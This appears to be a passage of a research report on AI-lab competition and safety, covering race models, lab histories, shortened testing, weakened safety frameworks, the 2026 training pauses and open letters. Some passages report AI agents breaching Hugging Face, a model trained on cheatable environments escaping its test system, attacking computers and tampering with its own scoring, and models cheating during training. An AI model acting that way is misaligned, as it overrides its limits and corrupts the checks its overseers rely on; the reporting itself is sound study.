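This would explain why executives ask governments to restrain work they spend billions on, since common rules would hold back their rivals too. Asking for rules doesn't show that they would accept strict ones. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

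### How much safety a race costs

The best-known model of the problem lets teams choose how much safety to give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

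c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know it, and hostility is at its maximum. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3, because its score (capability minus safety) is then 0.6, enough to hold off a rival that takes no precautions. The risk of disaster is 70%. With a lead of only 0.1, it would be 90%. If hostility falls to 0.5, the second team is less willing to risk disaster to win, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

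The next table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1, so the largest possible difference in capability counts exactly as much as dropping every precaution.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
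| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. So does knowledge of the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing settle on a moderate level of safety. Extra teams can lower the risk, though, if capability matters much more than shortcuts (µ = 6) and each team knows only its own capability. At hostility 0.5, the risk is then about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to need shortcuts.

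These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions, several of which are doubtful. The model assumes that the race has one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each team chooses its safety level once. It also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster harms every team equally. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face long before any team had won the race. The assumption that safety always slows a team down is also too simple. Pachocki notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method, was key to training the first AI assistants, so some safety research has helped companies sell products. The model applies best to precautions that do cause delay, such as holding back a finished model for another month of tests.

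### What later models change

*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers advancing through a series of steps, where one that skips precautions moves faster but endangers only itself. That describes a company risking its reputation better than it describes a risk of extinction. Other researchers tested the idea on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also took account of what their opponent had just done. People playing a simplified game may behave differently from chief executives, but the result supports the suspicion that a company that is losing will be the least careful.

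*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The further AI gets ahead of safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. When it is high, firms that follow their own interests can hold back together, and racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours restraint, but a race can persist even if safety advances almost as quickly as AI can.

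In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Anthropic's three unreleased models from the autumn of 2026 show that such progress is real. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of rivals' progress was safer, but their teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that can watch each other over months can also respond to restraint with restraint.

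Even so, being able to monitor a rival is not enough to end the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms keep racing until disaster arrives if they doubt that their rival would ever stop. Better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Rivals can also learn about a company's progress from its safety warnings. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The disclosure helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this trade-off and concludes that the most advanced developers will stay silent more often, because they lose most if a rival speeds up. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's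 plans, but OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding does not conclude that companies should keep quiet, because if a developer's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke a rival.

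### Companies founded on distrust

Several of today's competitors exist because their founders did not trust the developers already in the lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the court OpenAI began with a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission when he gave this account, so it is weaker evidence than the emails, which were not written for a trial.

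OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman heard that DeepMind, which was already established, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited.

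The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that let Musk become a dictator. Musk, who now has his own AI company, replied that he had had enough and later suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

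Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Amodei has said that the group believed in scaling as firmly as anyone but thought it needed safety work alongside it, and that they wanted to do this with people they trusted. Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 and left the company in May 2024. A month later, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. They promised to make safe superintelligence their only product and to protect the business from short-term commercial pressure, which was an implicit criticism of companies that sell chatbots. Reuters reported in September that the start-up had raised $1 billion.

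Google had a capable language model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but kept it from the general public, partly for fear of harming its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In April it combined its two main AI laboratories. Hinton told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft challenged its search business. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, and their success made Google hurry, though Google might have released a chatbot eventually anyway.

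### "Better us than someone less careful"

Many people at these companies believe that their own participation makes the race safer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attributes this view to the company's staff in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who still leads a team there, says developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

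The strongest form of the argument assumes that others will build superintelligence whatever a careful company does. A company that stayed out would lose its chance of getting there first, much of its influence over laws and industry habits, and access to the models that most need study. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI's 2018 charter holds that advocacy alone "would be insufficient" and that the company must be at the cutting edge.

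Suppose that the existing developers would run a 30% risk of disaster, a careful newcomer would run a 10% risk, and the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 30% to about 23%, but it also gives everyone else a reason to hurry. If that pressure raises every developer's risk by 7 percentage points, including the newcomer's, the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured how much the pressure actually raises the risk, so a founder who is confident of doing good by joining is partly guessing. Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests the effect is not negligible.

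A more basic objection is that every entrant can use the argument, and most have. Altman used it about Google, and Anthropic's founders used a version of it about OpenAI. If five companies each believe they are the only careful one, at least four are wrong. Each is also judging its own character, with a fortune depending on the answer. The belief is therefore poor evidence, because founders would hold it whether or not it was true, though one company may still be more careful than the rest.

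A company could make its claim more credible by saying in advance when it would stop. OpenAI's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise was weakened because OpenAI would decide which rivals had the right values, but it still contradicted the idea that OpenAI had to win. The principles Altman published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Its removal matters because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

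### The price of staying at the frontier

Pachocki recalls that around 2017, after consistent returns to scaling across several projects, OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had originally planned. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that the trial showed Musk and Altman agreed that building AI would take enormous amounts of money. Donations could not cover it, so OpenAI turned to investors, at first capping their returns so that it would have less reason to risk something catastrophic for profit. It has since restructured as a for-profit company. Fortune (2026) found that its latest mission statement omits the word "safely", which had been in every earlier tax filing. The wording of a tax form is weak evidence of daily practice, but investors now have seats on the board.

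By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming for a valuation approaching $2 trillion, Nolan writes, while OpenAI was said to want more than $1 trillion but had let its schedule slip towards 2027. A company about to go public has a strong reason to show investors that its newest model is the best. Even without greed, a developer would face pressure to keep building, because scaling is so expensive that it needs sales of its current model to pay for the next one. During a pause it would still be paying for its data centres while customers moved to a rival.

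Anthropic has tried to limit the power of its future shareholders. Under the structure in its public filing of October 26, a trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* This protects the directors from an angry shareholder vote, but the company could still run short of money.

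Governments have a financial interest too. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. An official who ordered a slowdown could wipe out a large amount of voters' savings to prevent a disaster that might never have come.

### Rivalry with China

Washington's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, in remarks Axios reported. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters."

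Bessent's conclusion follows if he is right about China. In the stag hunt above, the best reply to a rival who will certainly go fast is to go fast. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has offered some evidence for his premise, noting that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment soon after an October 2025 statement calling for a ban. But American companies were investing just as heavily, and a Chinese company's behavior during a race does not show whether China would keep an agreement that both sides could verify. Bessent's argument also does not justify going as fast as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as putting speed first, avoiding any limits on one's own side and trying to slow the other. A government could refuse to pause alone and still require thorough tests.

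The common reply to Bessent is that nobody wins a race towards something nobody can control. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this with two states. Uncontrolled superintelligence harms both, whoever builds it, and if the harm is large enough compared with the prize, a mutual moratorium is in each state's own interest. Some of the assumptions favour that result, since a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe while a pause is completely safe. Two of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban.

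In the same model, the leading state may prefer to pause while the trailing state keeps racing because it still sees a chance to overtake. This is a more serious obstacle to a slowdown than Bessent's blanket prediction, and it fits the experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks. An American lead might make the United States more willing to wait and China less willing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that rivals will race however large the shared catastrophe is. The two results conflict less than they seem to. If China will build an uncontrollable system anyway, Americans face the disaster whether or not they pause, so its size gives them no reason to hold back. The size matters only if one side's restraint can bring about the other's. In practice, that depends on whether each government could detect a large secret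 training run in time to respond.

The reply also addresses only systems that people might lose control of, while Bessent's fear covers AI that works exactly as its owners intend. A country with much better tools for breaking into computers could do great harm to its rivals without any superintelligence. An agreement that covered only the most dangerous training would leave that competition in place.

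### Building AI to defend against AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, whether or not their developer is first. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and he believes there is only a short time to use the best available ones to secure critical infrastructure. Later dangers would include engineered pathogens, criminals' agents that go further than their operators intended, and agents with their own objectives that bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Defenders would need AI that can invent new kinds of protection and stop rogue agents as they act.

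There is already an example of this argument in cybersecurity. When Anthropic found out what Mythos Preview could do, it restricted general access and launched Project Glasswing, which helps defenders repair affected software. A flaw that defenders fix in April is useless to an attacker who gets a comparable model in October, so a lead of a few months is valuable. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because even a very capable model cannot manufacture and distribute a vaccine as quickly as a company can send out a software update.

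But Project Glasswing better supports giving defenders early access to an existing model than training a stronger one. A stronger model brings new dangers until its developer knows how it behaves, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face breach. The need for defence also depends on what others do. If every developer trains a more powerful model in case a rival does, their precautions also drive the race. Pachocki warns against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness" and calls the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. He wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards, and hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily until those standards exist.

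## How has competition affected decisions about safety?

The clearest evidence that competition affects caution is that OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Shorter tests, late safety reports and a broken promise of computing power are more circumstantial evidence, because a company without rivals would also like to sell its products sooner. In 2026, however, both companies held back work on their most capable models while still competing with each other.

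### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It disbanded the team the following May. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, based on half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power.

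The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 units, or five a year. If the company was using 400 units a year by 2025, five would be little more than 1% of the total. OpenAI never said publicly how it would count the 20%, so outsiders could not have checked whether it was keeping the promise.

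Altman responded to Leike's criticism by saying that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. ChatGPT had made chips scarce and valuable inside OpenAI. Even a company with no rivals would have been tempted to use them for its products if it had millions of customers, so none of this shows that competition was the reason for the problems Leike described.

### Shorter tests

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), OpenAI executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024. Safety staff had nine days for their tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, a day before the conference began. It acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

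In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that, according to eight people familiar with the process, tests had become less thorough as OpenAI hurried to keep its lead. Staff and outside groups had days for work that had once taken months, and some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for seven months of alignment testing, according to mtslive's *OpenAI paces the frontier*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, which examined o3 before its release, also noted that it had done so in a relatively short time.

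OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. That claim is plausible for tests that consist of thousands of standard questions, but less convincing for dangers that somebody has to discover by trying unusual things, because automation can only repeat tests that people have already thought of. The eight sources blamed competition, but they were anonymous, and some may not have known why executives chose a particular date.

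### Models released before their safety reports

A safety report, often called a system card or model card, describes the tests a developer ran and what it found. It is most useful at or before release, when outsiders can still object. In 2025 three developers released important models without one:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Mid-April | The first release was "experimental" |
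| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None planned | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Only Google's case includes direct evidence about competition. In *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that faster launches were part of an effort to keep up with the industry. Doshi attributed the missing report to the model's experimental label rather than to the faster pace. The label is a weak excuse, since the public could already use the model. OpenAI's explanation is better because GPT-4.1 was less capable than some models the company had already assessed, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which models need a report.

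Google may have finished its tests in March and not written them up, so a late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor. But writing a report takes a few people a few weeks, which is little work compared with training the model. If companies skip even this step when they are busy, they are probably also under pressure to cut precautions that take more time and staff.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

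OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous ability. The version of April 15, 2025 added a clause that lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

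OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards achieve less once another developer has released a model that poses the same danger. If any criminal can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, refusing the same request elsewhere prevents little harm. This reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because a second badly aligned model adds a danger of its own. The clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard. If OpenAI requires a safeguard that blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocks 60%, OpenAI could switch to one that blocks 70% and still meet the condition about staying ahead, though perhaps not the one about overall risk.

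Anthropic already had a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Both clauses are direct evidence that the companies expected competition to affect their safety decisions, though they don't prove that either company has lowered a safeguard.

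Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it published the third version of the policy. These are the main changes:

| | Policy of September 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays deployment until they are | No automatic pause |
| When it would delay development | Whenever its ability to scale outruns its safety procedures | If it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
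| Status of future safeguards | Commitments tied to each level of danger | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
| Rivals | Relevant only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic aims to match or exceed their safety efforts |
| Reporting | Evaluations tied to particular models | Regular risk reports covering its models together |

In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Kaplan explained the change to Time by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), OpenAI and Google had published their own frameworks since 2023, as Anthropic had hoped, but no other company had promised to stop training, and the federal government had not legislated.

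Anthropic's change to its pledge is the strongest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company gave rivalry as its reason. The old pledge would have applied regardless of what other developers did, while the new one applies only if Anthropic judges that it is ahead. A developer that was behind could therefore keep training a model it considered dangerous without breaking its own rules. In return, the risk reports give outsiders more to examine and can reveal problems that a pass-or-fail result would hide, but they do not oblige anyone to stop.

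### When training outran checking

Safety practices sometimes erode without anyone deciding to weaken them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) admits that by the spring the company was producing training environments (reinforcement learning tasks with their tools and scoring rules) faster than its systems could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries hard to avoid.

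Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. To test the effects of such flaws, it later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system, attacked other computers and tampered with its own scoring. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved far less badly. Saving time by checking environments less carefully can therefore produce the behaviour that researchers fear.

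Anthropic did not attribute the backlog to competitors, and the freeze shows that it was willing to lose time to fix it. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped work on most new features. Rivals were releasing models throughout this period, so these decisions suggest that competition does not always override safety.

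### The pauses of August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a larger interruption. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It did so because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. It continued smaller training runs so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and test new safeguards.

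OpenAI had delayed releases before, but mtslive notes that this was the first time it had announced limits on further training and on its own use of its models. OpenAI estimated that one of the new safeguards, a monitoring system, used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) calls this "a substantial compute tax" and suspects that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company.

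On August 28, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a stronger model. This was consistent with the pause's purpose of improving safeguards before continuing. But it shows that a partial pause commits a company to little, since OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

Mills and Sabin (2026) recall in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting manual review.

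OpenAI announced its pause first, but Anthropic may have paused independently, since it was also responding to its own incidents from July and early August. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two rivals competing to look more careful without slowing so much that customers leave. This competition can improve safety as long as outsiders can tell real caution from the appearance of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

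### Anthropic's six-week delay

Unlike the two August pauses, the delay that Anthropic disclosed on November 30 did not follow an embarrassing incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic planned to spend most of that time improving the protection of the model's weights against theft and working on its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, by Johnson (2026), quotes him as saying that Anthropic could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

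Along with the delay, Anthropic halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and a first small step towards a legal speed limit. He proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

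The release halt is probably the most expensive of the three, because Anthropic cannot earn money from a model it does not sell. The halt came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, by Lotz (2026). A newly listed company might be expected to hurry, but it can also benefit from a reputation for care, especially when legislators are considering new rules.

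Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on reinforcement learning anyway, in which case it would have given up very little. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to find out by comparing the delay with the company's earlier schedule.

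By his own account, competition plays a large role in Amodei's decisions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Amodei (2026), committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But it left limits on the rate of progress to agreements between companies and governments, which would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was then willing to act alone only where Anthropic would lose little ground to competitors. The November measures went somewhat further.

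### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that when the AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

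The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying a single training run while its research continues. Its staff and existing models can still design experiments, improve training methods and do reinforcement learning, and pretraining can use whatever they have learned by the time it starts in January. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during the delay. If that model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days, compared with the full six weeks if all research stopped.

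A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Each generation reaches the researchers late, so it also contributes less to the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by Gould and Bostock (2026), used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
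|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These results come from the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The longer wait would achieve its two months only if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. The results are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

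Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison is apt if the danger depends mainly on when AI reaches some level of ability. It is less fair to the six-week delay, whose stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the time well, its next model could be much safer even though it arrives almost as soon.

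### What one company can achieve by slowing

A developer that slows down on its own can make its models less dangerous by closing loopholes in its training, watching its agents more closely and protecting its weights. Protecting the weights also affects the race, because a thief who copies them gets a frontier model without training one. A lone developer can also test a method such as a waiting period and find the practical problems before a government imposes it on everyone.

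A company that pauses alone cannot delay the whole field by much more than its own lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for six, a rival that maintains its pace will catch up after three. The delay may be slightly longer because followers learn from the leader's products and would have less to copy. Amodei estimates that a single American company could gain at most a few months, and all the American companies together perhaps 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. The July employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

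Amodei hopes to influence rivals by example. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they rejected which of its safety practices attracted them, and says these companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This is plausible because talented researchers are scarce, but he gives no numbers, and a company can take interest in a practice without adopting it. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety and a race towards superintelligence. He thinks this does more harm than good because even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

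The two effects are hard to compare. If a rival spends another month on tests because of Anthropic's example, but launches two months earlier because of Anthropic's newest model, the example has not made up for the hurry the model caused. The August pauses and the spread of safety frameworks since 2023 are both compatible with Amodei's hope, although OpenAI and Anthropic later made their frameworks easier to relax.

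### What would show that competition was the cause?

Even a company's own explanation of a safety decision is imperfect evidence. Executives have a reason to blame competition for decisions they would have made anyway, because pressure from rivals sounds better than a desire for revenue. Conversely, a company that rushed to beat a rival may prefer to attribute its speed to efficient testing.

Records written before a decision would be more reliable. An email ordering an earlier launch because of a competitor's event, and listing the tests to be skipped, would nearly prove that competition had reduced safety testing in that case. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show how revealing such documents can be, but they mostly concern OpenAI's early years. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could collect similar evidence as decisions are made, and publish it if their contracts allowed.

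Researchers could also compare many launches, recording for each one how long testers had the final model, how much stronger it was than the last, how much of the testing was automatic, and whether a rival had just launched something or was about to. The best comparisons would use rivals' dates that the company could not influence, such as Google's conference. If testers usually had 30 days in quiet months but 10 just before a rival's event, competition would be the likely reason. Automation, impatience for revenue or neglect would be better explanations if testers had 10 days in both cases.

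Developers do not publish the dates needed to study how competition affects safety testing, and the cases that reach the press are not a fair sample. Employees contact reporters when a launch feels reckless, but a company that delays a model to give its testers two more months may never disclose the delay.

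## What have the open letters asked for, and what came of them?

A company that can't risk slowing down alone needs either an agreement with its rivals or a rule that binds them all. Researchers have used open letters to ask for both. Their two boldest requests, for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, were not met. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies made a milder request, for help building the means to slow down later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but the federal government has shown little interest in slowing development.

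Four of the six letters below came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit. Its founders include MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023).

| Date | Request | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | 11,251 people, including Hinton, LeCun, Hassabis and Musk | $10 million from Musk for research |
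| 2017 | 23 principles for developing AI | 5,720 people, including heads of AI companies | Lawmakers quoted them, but nobody enforced them |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on training models stronger than GPT-4 | 31,810 people, including Bengio and Russell | No pause |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others | Three heads of frontier developers were on record about the risk |
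| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 people, including Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | No prohibition |
| July 2026 | American support for an international effort to make pacing possible | 1,324 employees of AI companies by August 2 | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The signature totals are a poor guide to what researchers think, because members of the public could also sign FLI's letters. They are also unreliable. Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that people had maliciously added false names to the pause letter before its launch. One copy of the 2025 statement shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while FLI's own list of letters gives the higher figure in the table. It is more useful to look at who signed each letter and what they agreed to.

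### Letters that almost everyone could sign

The 2015 letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by January 11. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Hardly anyone who builds AI could object to that. Oren Etzioni signed, though he thought powerful AI was a long way off. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to take an AI survey because he found its questions alarmist, also signed. Another signatory was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips that frontier developers use to train their models.

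Of the six letters, this one has the clearest result. On January 15, Musk promised $10 million for research grants to carry out its recommendations, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Musk had attended the conference and might have given the money without a letter, but the request was one that a single rich signatory could afford to meet.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), named after the Californian conference where researchers drew them up, went further on paper. Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and under principle 22, AI that can recursively improve itself must be subject to strict control. Leaders of AI companies and sceptics of existential risk such as LeCun agreed to the principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

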